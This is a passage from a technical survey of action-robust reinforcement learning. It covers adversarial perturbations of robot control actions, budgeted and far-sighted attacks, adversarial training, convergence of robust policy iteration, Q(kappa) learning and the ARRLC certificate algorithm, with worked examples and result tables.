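| Agent randomises, adversary sees the draw | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Adversary commits to one action | 0.81 | 1 |

With clipping, the agent gets 0.905 instead of 1 because the adversary's noise no longer helps it as much as it hurts. If the agent draws 1 or −1 and the adversary adds 0.1, a 1 stays at 1 while a −1 becomes −0.9. The adversary has to randomise between −0.1 and 0.1 to hold the agent to 0.905.

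Tessler and colleagues define both players' policies as functions of the state alone, so their adversary doesn't see which action the agent sampled. Kamalaruban and colleagues state that both players choose simultaneously. Nie and colleagues are less consistent. They define the noise as depending only on the state, and their Bellman equation uses one perturbation for the whole distribution of actions. But the version of their algorithm that learns a randomised policy computes a separate perturbation for each sampled action, which makes the adversary stronger.

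The convergence proof also replaces $\max_a\min_\delta$ with $\min_\delta\max_a$ without justification. The two can differ. For the squared reward at $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first is 0.81 and the second is 1. The replacement looks unnecessary, since an agent that commits first needs only the $\max_a\min_\delta$ form, so this error in the proof doesn't show that the method fails.

Whether to assume that the adversary sees the agent's sampled action depends on the fault. An extra load on one side of a robot pulls the same way whatever action the agent samples. Friction opposes movement in either direction, so it behaves like an adversary that has seen the action. An attacker who has broken into the motor controller sees each command before altering it, and most research on deliberate attacks assumes this.

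### Attacks with a limited budget

So far the adversary has had the same power at every step. An attacker who wants to save energy or avoid notice might prefer to wait and then add a large perturbation. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) compares an attacker that must spread its effort evenly over time with one that can plan ahead. Both can read the agent's neural network and see its actions, but the planner also needs a copy of the simulator.

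At each step, the myopic attack follows a gradient towards an action that looks bad, then shrinks the change to fit a budget $b$. The true reward function is unavailable, so the attack uses the agent's Q-function instead. If the agent has none, the attack uses the probability the agent gives to each action, assuming that a trained agent rarely chooses bad ones.

The look-ahead attack has a total budget $B$ for a window of $H$ steps. At each step it:

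1. runs copies of the agent and the simulator forward to the end of the window;
2. computes a perturbation for every step along the way;
3. shrinks the whole sequence to fit the remaining budget;
4. applies only the first perturbation, subtracts its size from the budget and plans again with a window one step shorter.

A budget can also be shared between motors. An $\ell_1$ limit bounds the sum of the sizes of the changes, so a budget of 1 allows a change of 1 to one motor or 0.5 to each of two. An $\ell_2$ limit bounds the square root of the sum of their squares, so the same budget allows about 0.71 to each of two. The additive adversary's component-wise limit $\varepsilon$ applies to each motor separately, so $\varepsilon=1$ would allow a change of 1 to each.

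To compare the attacks fairly, Lee and colleagues set $b=B/H$. Their main test was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with one control for its vertical engine and one for its side engines. With budgets of 3 to 5 and windows of 5 or 10 steps, the myopic attack could change the action by between 0.3 and 1 per step on a range of −1 to 1, far more than the 0.1 used above. At the smallest budget with the shorter window, only the look-ahead attack lowered the reward of an agent trained with PPO. At a budget of 5, both attacks lowered the reward, and the look-ahead attack did so severely. The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger on a simulated two-legged walker and on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, although its advantage shrank as budgets grew. Each comparison used only ten episodes, so the ordering is more reliable than the size of any one gap.

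The attacks also revealed where the agents were weak. In nearly every Lunar Lander episode, the attack used most of its budget on the vertical engine. In one episode, it made a craft that had already touched down lift off again and hover, burning fuel until time ran out. Concentrating the budget on a few moments did less damage than spreading it out, because the agent had time to recover between perturbations.

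The attack harmed agents trained with a Q-learning method more than those trained with PPO. Lee and colleagues suggest that PPO's randomness during training made its agents more robust. Randomness in the agents' actions during the attack is a less likely explanation, since the attacker saw every action before changing it.

A budget shared across time doesn't fit the NR-MDP as defined, because what the adversary may do at each step depends on how much of the budget it has already used. Adding the remaining budget to the state would restore the Markov property, but the agent would then have to know or guess how much the adversary had left.

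### Training against the myopic attack

Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, trained Lunar Lander agents under the myopic attack, which altered every action during 15,000 episodes of PPO, with a budget of 1 per step. They trained seven agents for each type of limit. On their scale, a reward above 2.5 means the craft landed and switched off its engine, 1 to 2.5 means it landed but kept the engine running, and less than 1 means it crashed or flew away.

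| Limit on the attack | Standard agent, no attack | Standard agent, attacked | Robust agent, no attack | Robust agent, attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $\ell_1$ | 2.21 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| $\ell_2$ | 2.21 | 0.60 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

The training clearly protected the agents against the attack it used. The robust agents even did better under attack than without it, although the $\ell_1$ difference is well within the spread between episodes and could be chance. Since a worst-case adversary can always leave the action alone, the attack was probably no longer close to the worst case by the end of training. One likely reason is that the attack uses a substitute for the reward. It steers towards actions to which the agent assigns low probability, and an agent that always trains with this push can learn to rely on it. The 2020 experiment didn't test the agents against any other attack, so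 it gives little information about their robust value.

### Newer attacks

In December 2024, *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) still described research on action attacks and defences as limited. In 2025, Nie and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether foresight makes an attack more damaging. They fixed the limit on each perturbation and varied only how the attacker chooses the perturbation. A greedy attacker minimises an ordinary Q-function, which assumes that later actions will not be disturbed, while a far-sighted attacker minimises one that accounts for its own later attacks. The table gives average rewards for standard TD3 agents, from at least ten training runs per task.

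| Task | No noise | Random noise | Greedy attack | Far-sighted attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 5548 | 5447 | 3435 | 719 |
| Walker2d | 3953 | 3925 | 1938 | 740 |
| Hopper | 3155 | 2145 | 1110 | 621 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745 | 8985 | 5984 | 2941 |

In Ant, random noise reduces the reward by 2%, while the far-sighted attack reduces it by 87%. This supports the 2019 finding with much more data, and shows that planning helps an attacker a great deal even without a shared budget, when it can't save noise for later steps. Testing with random noise is therefore a very poor guide to the worst case.

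*Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) makes the perturbation proportional to the command. Each motor has its own factor $\delta_i$, and a command $a_i$ becomes $a_i+\delta_i a_i$. A factor of −0.3 means the motor delivers 70% of the commanded value. A command of zero stays at zero, which isn't true of additive noise. The factors stay fixed for an episode, so this adversary can't react to what happens during it. An evolutionary search finds damaging factors in advance by testing them on an agent trained only on recorded data.

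Such agents are likely to be vulnerable because their training keeps them close to the recorded actions, while making up for a weak motor may require commands that the recordings don't contain. Ayabe and colleagues therefore continue the training in a simulator with the faults switched on in some episodes. This made the agents more robust than learning from recordings alone, and worked best when the faults in training matched those in the test. But the search for the worst faults uses the agent from before this extra training, so those faults may no longer be the worst ones for the retrained agent.

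An attacker may not have access to the agent's network. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes LcBT, an attack by Luo and colleagues for this situation. LcBT divides the continuous action space into a tree of smaller and smaller regions and searches the tree for damaging actions, estimating their long-term effect from trajectories.

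## Policy iteration for the two formulations

Policy iteration solves an ordinary MDP by alternately computing the value of the current policy and switching in every state to the action with the highest Q-value. Hoffman and Karp extended the method to two-player games in 1966, and Tessler and colleagues adapted it to the PR-MDP under the name Probabilistic Robust Policy Iteration, or PR-PI. They could have used value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly, but preferred policy iteration because actor-critic methods build on it.

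### One round of PR-PI

PR-PI starts from any policy $\bar\pi_0$ for the adversary. Round $k$ has two steps:

1. Hold the adversary at $\bar\pi_k$ and find the agent's best policy $\pi_k$ against it. Call the resulting value $v_k$.
2. In every state, switch the adversary to the action with the lowest Q-value under $v_k$, which gives $\bar\pi_{k+1}(s)\in\arg\min_b Q_{v_k}(s,b)$.

The algorithm stops when the adversary's policy no longer changes.

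Step 1 takes most of the computation. With the adversary fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, which any MDP method can solve. Step 2 only compares the Q-values within each state. In most two-player games this step would be much harder, because the adversary would have to account for the agent's response to its new choice. In a PR-MDP the agent's term doesn't depend on $b$, so the adversary can ignore that response. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues, 2015) describes the same simplification for turn-based games, where only one player acts in each state. A PR-MDP becomes a turn-based game if the state also records who is in control.

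This example reuses the cliff edge and the safe path, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$. Policy iteration begins with a harmless adversary that heads for the edge, goes forward there and walks on the path. The agent always goes forward at the edge and walks on the path, so the table lists only its choice in the start state.

| Round | Adversary at start / edge / path | Agent at start | Edge value | Path value | Start value |
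|---:|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | edge / forward / walk | edge | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 | path / step off / stop | path | 4.74 | 7.2 | 6.48 |
| 2 | edge / step off / stop | path | 4.74 | 7.2 | 6.26 |

After round 0, the adversary correctly switches to stepping off the edge and stopping on the path, but it wrongly sends the agent from the start to the path. It does so because the round-0 values assume that nobody steps off the edge, which makes the edge look better for the agent. Round 1 lowers the edge's value to 4.74, so the adversary sends the agent there instead. Nothing changes after round 2, and the final value of 6.26 matches the robust value found earlier.

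Each intermediate value $v_k$ is the agent's best result against one particular adversary, which may not be the worst, so the agent is not guaranteed to earn it. The agent's policy in round 0 earns 9 against the harmless adversary, but its robust value is only 4.26. Stopping PR-PI early would therefore give too optimistic a figure.

Tessler and colleagues note that the algorithm still converges if the players swap roles. It then solves the adversary's problem fully and improves the agent one step at a time. If the agent starts by planning to go to the edge, the start-state value rises from 4.26 to 6.26, and the current agent can guarantee each value along the way.

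### Why the value can only fall

Write $T^{\bar\pi}$ for the agent's Bellman operation when the adversary follows $\bar\pi$:

$$(T^{\bar\pi}v)(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q_v(s,a)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\bar\pi}\big[Q_v(s,b)\big].$$

The value $v_k$ is the fixed point of $T^{\bar\pi_k}$. The adversary's new policy minimises the second term in every state, so applying that policy's Bellman operator once to $v_k$ gives $Tv_k\le v_k$, where $T$ is the Bellman operator of the whole game. The function $Tv_k$ is the value if the new adversary acts for one step and the old one from then on.

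If the new adversary acts for two steps, the value can't be higher than for one, because lower values for later states never raise the value of an earlier one. The same holds for each further step. In the limit, the new adversary acts forever and the value is $v_{k+1}$, so $v_{k+1}\le v_k$ in every state. The sequence also can't fall below $v^*$, since the agent's best result against any one adversary is at least its best result against the worst. Tessler and colleagues prove this for zero-sum Markov games, which include the PR-MDP.

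If there are finitely many actions, PR-PI must reach the exact solution, because the adversary has only finitely many deterministic policies and the value falls in at least one state each round until it satisfies the game's Bellman equation.

### Moving the adversary part of the way

Soft PR-PI replaces the adversary's full switch with a partial one. If $\bar\pi'$ is the new policy from step 2, the next adversary is

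$$\bar\pi_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k+\eta\,\bar\pi',\qquad 0<\eta\le1.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the adversary follows its old policy with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.1. Setting $\eta=1$ gives PR-PI.

Tessler and colleagues derive the update from the Frank-Wolfe method, which minimises a smooth function over a convex set. At each step, the method approximates the function linearly around the current point, finds the point of the set where that approximation is lowest, and moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way there. The result is always a valid policy because any mixture of two policies is a policy. An ordinary gradient step could produce a negative probability, or probabilities that don't add up to 1.

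The linear problem looks different from the adversary's greedy reply, but it has the same solution. If an adversary puts a little more probability on action $b$ in state $s$, the value changes in proportion to $d(s)\,Q(s,b)$, where $d(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which play visits $s$. The linear approximation for a candidate policy $h$ is therefore, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_b h(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b).$$

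This is smallest when $h$ puts all its probability on the action with the lowest Q-value in each state, which is the greedy reply. The frequency $d(s)$ affects a state's weight but not which action is worst there.

There is an exception when $d(s)=0$. *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space and Conservative Policy Iteration* (Scherrer and Geist, 2014), whose single-agent result Tessler and colleagues adapt, shows the weighting by visits explicitly, and this weighting leaves the choice in unvisited states open. In round 0 of the example, play from the start state never reaches the path, so the gradient does not push the adversary to stop there. This only delays the answer in the example, but suppose the start also led to a third place that looked neither best nor worst. Neither player would go there, and the adversary might never discover that it could do great harm there. Starting some episodes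 in every state prevents this.

### How fast it converges

In a PR-MDP, the agent's best one-step result against a mixture of two adversaries is the same mixture of its best results against each. The argument for the falling value therefore also gives

$$v_{k+1}\le(1-\eta)\,v_k+\eta\,Tv_k.$$

Subtract $v^*=Tv^*$ from both sides. Since $T$ shrinks differences by at least the factor $\gamma$,

$$\lVert v_{k+1}-v^*\rVert_\infty\le(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\lVert v_k-v^*\rVert_\infty.$$

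With $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 0.9 at $\eta=1$ and 0.99 at $\eta=0.1$. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its initial value therefore takes at most about 44 rounds at $\eta=1$ and 460 at $\eta=0.1$. Each round includes solving an MDP for the agent.

These bounds are for the worst case. In the example, PR-PI needed two updates. With $\eta=0.1$, the start-state value matches 6.26 up to rounding after just under 50 updates. The bound at $\eta=1$ is no better than the one for value iteration, whose rounds take far less computation, so it doesn't explain why policy iteration usually finishes quickly.

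Two papers on related robust MDPs bound the number of rounds policy iteration needs to reach an exact solution. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) covers uncertainty sets that are polytopes, with an adversary that chooses separately for each state and action. For 100 states, two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, its bound is a little over a million rounds, which is loose but far below the $2^{100}$ deterministic policies. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) treats sets that bound the largest change in any transition probability. Its proof uses the same two properties as above, values that move in one direction and an error that shrinks by a constant factor. It uses them to show that the worst action in the current policy can't stay in use for more than a fixed number of rounds.

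### The case for small steps

With exact values, small steps only slow the algorithm down. The argument for them comes from single-agent policy iteration with estimated values, where a small error can change which action looks best in many states, and a full step adopts all those changes at once. Conservative policy iteration (Kakade and Langford, 2002) mixes only a fraction of the new policy into the old one. Soft PR-PI updates the adversary's policy in the same way.

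Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, proved that the conservative method's error guarantee can be arbitrarily better than that of full steps. The conservative guarantee depends on how well the training states cover the states that the optimal policy visits, whereas the guarantee for full steps depends on how well they cover every state that any sequence of policies might reach. However, if each improvement step has error $e$, the conservative method's number of iterations can grow like $1/e^2$ instead of $\log(1/e)$.

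Scherrer also tested the methods on about 800 randomly generated problems with 50 to 200 states. Full steps gave the worst and most variable results on average, and a fixed step of 0.1 did clearly better. Scherrer left out Kakade and Langford's rule for choosing the step size because it was too slow. On one problem with 100 states, it ran for several million iterations. A method that takes full steps but keeps all its earlier policies and runs them in sequence matched the conservative methods on average and varied less.

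Ghavamzadeh and Lazaric (2021), in *Conservative and Greedy Approaches to Classification-Based Policy Iteration*, found that the conservative method, which takes small steps, needs more iterations, and so more samples, to reach the same accuracy as full steps. They also found that it may settle on policies no better than those from full steps.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to two players. Tessler and colleagues think it reasonable to expect Soft PR-PI to tolerate errors better than PR-PI, but they left the error analysis to future work. The difficulty is that only the adversary's policy changes slowly. The agent solves its problem from scratch each round, and a small change in the adversary's policy can completely change the agent's best policy.

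This happens in the cliff example with $\eta=0.1$. After three updates of the adversary, the edge is worth 7.82 and the path 7.78, so the agent goes to the edge. After the fourth, the edge is worth 7.37 and the path 7.72, so the agent switches to the path. The probability that an episode goes to the edge falls from 97% to 7% in one round, even though the adversary moved only a tenth of the way to its new policy. A critic trained almost entirely on play at the edge would now have to estimate values for play on the path. In single-agent conservative policy iteration, the mix of visited states changes gradually, and the error analysis relies on this gradual change.

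Swapping the players' roles should reduce the problem, because the player that jumps would then control only a fraction $\alpha$ of the actions. With $\alpha=\eta=0.1$, the executed policy in any state can move by a total-variation distance of up to 0.91 per round in Soft PR-PI as written, but only 0.19 with the roles swapped. Small differences in each state can still add up over an episode, so these distances are not error bounds.

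### Where the method breaks for the NR-MDP

In an NR-MDP the agent's step is the same as before, because a fixed adversary still leaves the agent with an ordinary MDP. The adversary's step changes. In each state it now has to solve

$$\min_{\bar\pi}\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,b\sim\bar\pi}\big[Q_{v_k}\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)\big],$$

where both players may randomise. The agent's best answer depends on $\bar\pi$, so the maximum no longer drops out. A single gradient call holds the agent at its current policy and finds the adversary's best reply to that, which is a different problem.

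In the squared-reward example with $\alpha=0.1$, the algorithm cycles forever. When the agent commands 1, the adversary's best reply is −1. The agent then switches to −1 to match the adversary, which gives a reward of 1. The adversary replies with 1, the agent switches to match it again, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm's value estimate is 1 in every round, but the true value of the game is 0.81.

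Small steps dampen the cycle but don't remove the error. With $\eta=0.1$, the adversary ends up choosing −1 and 1 about equally often, and the reported value settles near 0.83. The adversary would have to choose 0 to reach 0.81, but the gradient call never returns that action.

Solving the minimax problem exactly restores convergence. Tessler and colleagues state that the error then shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ per round, as in PR-PI. With finitely many actions, the problem in each state is a matrix game, which Perolat and colleagues solve by linear programming. This soon becomes impractical for robots. For the seven-jointed arm with its 2187 actions, the matrix for a single state has almost 4.8 million entries. *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games* (2022) replaces the exact worst case in the Bellman equation with a smooth approximation and bounds the resulting error.

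Even with exact solutions, the algorithm can find the right value and still return a policy that isn't robust. In the squared-reward game, the adversary correctly settles on 0. The agent's best replies to 0 include always commanding 1, which earns 0.81 against this adversary but has a robust value of only 0.64. The PR-MDP doesn't have this problem, because any best reply to the final adversary chooses an action with the highest $Q^*$ in every state. In an NR-MDP, swapping the roles avoids the problem, since the agent's policy then comes from the minimax step and can randomise as needed.

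Tessler and colleagues nevertheless base their neural-network method for both formulations on Soft PR-PI, and describe it as a heuristic for the NR-MDP.

### What the guarantees assume

The convergence results require finitely many states, a fully known model and an exact solution at every step. Neural networks do not meet the last condition because their value estimates always contain some error.

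Perolat and colleagues had already bounded the effect of such errors for ordinary two-player policy iteration, which includes PR-PI with full steps when there are finitely many actions. If the values are wrong by at most $e$ and the greedy step by at most $e'$, the policy ends up within

$$\frac{2\gamma e+e'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

of the best achievable value. At $\gamma=0.9$ this equals $180e+100e'$. In the cliff example, where no value exceeds 10, an error of 0.05 in the values would already allow a loss of 9. The bound applies to the player that improves one step at a time. In PR-PI as written that is the adversary, so the roles have to be swapped before it limits the loss in the agent's robust value.

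Pérolat, Piot and colleagues (2016), in *Softened Approximate Policy Iteration for Markov Games*, used quasi-Newton optimisation to soften policy iteration. This made it considerably more stable and improved its results on randomly constructed two-player games. The finding supports softer updates in games, but the method's updates differ from those of Soft PR-PI.

Later analyses of zero-sum games in general allow approximate solutions. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) builds on the 2015 error analysis, using policy-gradient steps to approximate one player's best reply and counting the remaining gap as an error in that round. *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023) gives performance bounds for approximated value functions, and these bounds fall to zero when the approximation is exact.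 Neither analysis is specific to Soft PR-PI, which changes the adversary's policy slowly and fully re-solves the agent's.

With approximation, the value may also stop falling steadily, since the proof compares exact values from one round to the next. For a single agent, *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) restores steady improvement with approximated values and provides a critic that works with DDPG. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) comes closer to the difficulty that Tessler and colleagues described. It mixes each player's improved policy into the old one so that neither policy changes abruptly, but it covers fixed-length games in which the players don't see the full state.

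Policy iteration also requires a known model. Liu and colleagues remove this requirement for the PR-MDP by learning from episodes of play.

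## Learning from samples, with guarantees

With only one change, Q-learning can learn a robust policy for the PR-MDP without a known model. Klima and colleagues make this change and prove that the estimates eventually converge. Liu and colleagues also bound the number of episodes the agent needs.

### Preparing for attacks without experiencing them

During training, an agent using Q(κ) behaves like any other Q-learner. It mostly takes the action with the highest Q-value, and with a small fixed probability it explores by acting at random. Only the update differs. After action $a$ in state $s$ gives reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, the agent sets

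$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\beta\Big[r+\gamma\big((1-\alpha)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\alpha\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\big)-Q(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the learning rate. The letter κ is the name that Klima and colleagues give to the operator in the inner brackets, which values the next state. The possibility of an attack enters only through this formula, so no adversary has to act during training. The agent does have to know $\alpha$, or guess it.

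Expected SARSA(κ) replaces the maximum with the average value under the agent's own policy, including its random exploration:

$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')+\alpha\min_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

Cliff Walking, a standard test world, shows the difference. The agent moves on a grid of four rows and twelve columns, with the start and the goal at opposite ends of the bottom row and a cliff between them. Each move costs 1. Stepping into the cliff costs 100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves along the edge. Suppose that the current estimates are correct for an undisturbed world without discounting, and that the agent has just moved onto the first square above the cliff. Going right from there is worth −11, going up or left −13, and stepping down −113. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a 10% exploration rate, the four methods compute these targets for the move:

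| Method | What it assumes about the next action | Target |
|---|---|---:|
| Q-learning | always the best | −12.0 |
| Expected SARSA | the best, apart from exploration | −14.7 |
| Q(κ) | the worst with probability 0.1 | −22.2 |
| Expected SARSA(κ) | both exploration and attacks | −24.6 |

An agent that learns without ever being attacked must still experience the harm an attack would do. It can learn that stepping down is worth −113 only by stepping down, so it has to fall during its own exploration. This is harmless in a simulator but would be a serious obstacle on a real power grid, one of the applications Klima and colleagues have in mind.

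### What the convergence proofs cover

For a fixed $\alpha$, both methods converge with probability 1 to a robust Q-function under the usual conditions for Q-learning: finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The proof uses a 1997 result by Szepesvári and Littman, which shows that Q-learning still converges if one replaces the maximum with any operation that never magnifies the difference between two Q-functions. The averages in both methods have this property for the same reason that the PR-MDP's Bellman operation is a contraction.

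The two methods don't converge to the same function, though. The proof for Expected SARSA(κ) keeps the exploration rate fixed, so the method converges to the value function of an agent that never stops exploring. If the exploration rate and $\alpha$ are both 0.1, the agent follows its preferred policy on 81% of steps and explores at random on 9%, while the adversary chooses the action on the other 10%. Klima and colleagues conjecture that the method also converges if the exploration rate falls to zero.

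Both methods also provably converge to the ordinary, non-robust Q-function if $\alpha$ shrinks to zero during learning (for Expected SARSA(κ), exploration must fade as well). The pessimistic term changes the Q(κ) target by at most $\gamma\alpha$ times the largest gap in value between the best and worst actions in any state, which vanishes as $\alpha$ does. A designer could therefore start with a cautious agent and make it less cautious later. The proofs assume $\gamma<1$, but all the experiments use $\gamma=1$.

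### Two agents steering one robot

Critical systems often have several controllers, of which an attacker might capture one. In the two-agent version, both agents receive the same reward and share one table of Q-values for pairs of actions. An attack hits only one agent at a time, each with probability $\alpha/2$. For Q(κ), the value of a state becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\max_{a_1,a_2}Q+\frac{\alpha}{2}\min_{a_1}\max_{a_2}Q+\frac{\alpha}{2}\min_{a_2}\max_{a_1}Q.$$

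Klima and colleagues describe the attacker as all-knowing and moving last, but in their formula, $\min_{a_1}\max_{a_2}$, the healthy agent moves last, picking its action knowing what the captured agent does. An attacker that moved last would give $\max_{a_2}\min_{a_1}$, which is never higher and may be much lower. The convergence proof works for either order.

### The tests of Q(κ)

Klima and colleagues tested the single-agent methods on Cliff Walking and the two-agent methods on Puddle World. In Puddle World, two agents move one robot across a grid, where one agent controls vertical movement and the other controls horizontal movement. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and entering a puddle carries a penalty of 100 and sends the robot back to the start.

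The first experiment compared three conditions during training: no disturbance, random replacement of 10% of the actions, and attacks on 10% of the steps. All agents used an exploration rate of 0.1, and the κ methods used $\alpha=0.1$. Over the first 100 episodes, averaged over 300 runs, the κ methods earned more reward than Q-learning, Expected SARSA and SARSA (which uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next). The lead was clearest under attack. Over 100,000 episodes, averaged over ten runs, the κ methods beat Q-learning and SARSA and did at least as well as Expected SARSA.

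The second experiment is closer to the method's purpose. The agents trained for 100,000 undisturbed episodes and then faced 50,000 episodes with attack probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2, with $\alpha$ set to the true attack probability each time. In Puddle World, Q(κ) did best over the whole range. Even at 0.001, it found a safer route that was as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. In Cliff Walking, the κ methods were sometimes only level with SARSA or Expected SARSA. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the small number of short, safe routes. Of the 13 moves on the shortest route, 11 start next to the cliff, and at $\alpha=0.1$ the chance of making all 11 without a takeover is 31%. On a route two moves longer, a single takeover can send the agent off the cliff only from the start square, so any method with a little caution will take that route. SARSA is already that cautious,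 since an agent that explores 10% of the time among four actions steps off the edge by accident on 2.5% of its moves there.

In the third experiment, the agents trained with $\alpha=0.1$ but faced other attack probabilities near that value. The κ methods still beat the baselines in most cases. Their advantage was clear in Puddle World, but in Cliff Walking they performed about as well as SARSA, whose results varied widely between runs. It is encouraging that a rough guess at $\alpha$ was good enough, but not very surprising, because a policy changes only when $\alpha$ crosses a threshold at which another route becomes better. In the earlier example of the cliff edge and the safe path, every $\alpha$ between 0.028 and 1 leads to the same choice. A world with many routes of slightly different risk would be a harder test.

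### One episode of ARRLC

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Certificates (ARRLC), outputs after each episode an upper bound on how far its policy is from optimal. A designer can use this bound to decide when to stop training, which a guarantee of convergence in the limit doesn't allow.

The setting is an episode of $H$ steps with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1. For every state, action and step $h$, ARRLC stores an optimistic estimate $\overline Q_h$, which starts at the highest possible remaining reward, $H-h+1$, and a pessimistic estimate $\underline Q_h$, which starts at 0. An episode then goes as follows:

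1. In each state, the agent proposes the action with the highest $\overline Q_h$, and the adversary proposes the one with the lowest $\underline Q_h$. The algorithm executes the adversary's action with probability $\alpha$ and the agent's otherwise.
2. The algorithm adds the observed reward and next state to its averages and counts for the executed action. These give an estimated reward $\hat r_h$ and estimated transition probabilities $\hat P_h$.
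3. After the last step, it works backwards from $h=H$ and recomputes
$$\overline Q_h=\min\{H-h+1,\ \hat r_h+\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+\theta_h\},\qquad \underline Q_h=\max\{0,\ \hat r_h+\hat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-\theta_h\}.$$
The margin $\theta_h$ is large for actions with few observations and shrinks as they accumulate.
4. It picks new policies for both players from these estimates. Each state's upper value $\overline V_h$ is $1-\alpha$ times $\overline Q_h$ for the agent's action plus $\alpha$ times $\overline Q_h$ for the adversary's. The lower value $\underline V_h$ uses $\underline Q_h$ in the same way.
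5. The interval from $\underline V_1$ to $\overline V_1$ in the start state is the certificate for the agent's new policy. At the end of training, the algorithm returns the policy with the narrowest interval.

Both players explore without taking random actions. An untried action has the highest possible optimistic value, which leads the agent to try it, and the lowest possible pessimistic value, which leads the adversary to try it too.

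With high probability, the four relevant values are always in the order

$$\overline V\ \ge\ V^*\ \ge\ V^{\overline\pi}\ \ge\ \underline V,$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable robust value and $V^{\overline\pi}$ is the robust value of the agent's current policy. The width of the interval therefore bounds the policy's shortfall, and its lower end is a reward the policy can count on against the worst adversary of strength $\alpha$. The order holds even while the algorithm is wrong about which action is worst. If the adversary's chosen action isn't really the worst one, its optimistic value is still at least the value of the worst, so $\overline V$ doesn't drop too low.

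Unlike Q(κ), ARRLC carries out the adversary's actions during training. It needs data from the states that takeovers lead to, and in a PR-MDP it can always collect this data, because the adversary can take only actions that are also available to the agent. This is an advantage over robust MDPs, where the worst-case model may send the agent to states it can never reach in training. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, construct problems of this kind in which no algorithm's average shortfall goes to zero, however many episodes it plays.

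The idea of certificates comes from *Policy Certificates* (2018), whose algorithm ORLC has the same structure as ARRLC but no adversary. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes certificates as a natural test for deployment, where an engineer releases the current policy only if its possible shortfall is below a chosen tolerance and otherwise collects more data.

With the constants in the pseudocode of Liu and colleagues, this gate would stay shut for a very long time. One part of the margin is

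$$\frac{(24H^2+7H+7)\,\iota}{3N},\qquad \iota=\log\frac{2SAHK}{\delta},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the action in that state at that step, $K$ is the number of episodes and $\delta$ sets the allowed probability of error. At $H=100$ this is about $80{,}000\,\iota/N$. Since one step's reward is at most 1, neither estimate can leave its starting value until the margin falls below 1 somewhere. For a Cliff Walking grid with 48 states, four actions and $\delta=0.1$, that takes about 2.2 million episodes, and until then the certificate only places the value between 0 and 100. Training runs of ordinary length need much smaller margins, which the proof doesn't cover.

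### How many episodes are enough

The regret of ARRLC is the sum, over all $K$ episodes, of the current policy's shortfall in robust value. Liu and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms, it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^3.$$

The reward lost to simulated takeovers during training doesn't count towards this sum. For large $K$ the first term dominates, and dividing it by $K$ gives an average shortfall of $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$. The same bound holds for the average certificate, and the narrowest certificate can't be wider than the average. To bring the shortfall down to $\varepsilon$ (here the accuracy sought, not a bound on noise), ARRLC therefore needs about

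$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes. Halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as many.

The second term adds $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon$ episodes, which is more than the main term unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/S$. (Liu and colleagues give the threshold as $H/S$, but the two terms in their theorem are equal at $1/S$.) With 48 states, the main term is larger only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 100.

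Liu and colleagues also give a method that doesn't estimate transition probabilities. Action Robust Q-learning with UCB-Hoeffding (AR-UCBH) keeps the two Q-estimates but, like Q-learning, updates them only for the action just executed. To keep its output stable, it changes its policy only when the new one has a better lower bound. The main term in its sample bound is $SAH^5/\varepsilon^2$, which is $H^2$ times that of the model-based method. At $H=100$ this is a factor of 10,000, although constants and logarithms also affect the true ratio. In exchange, the algorithm doesn't have to store a probability for every possible next state.

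### Why the adversary's actions cost nothing extra

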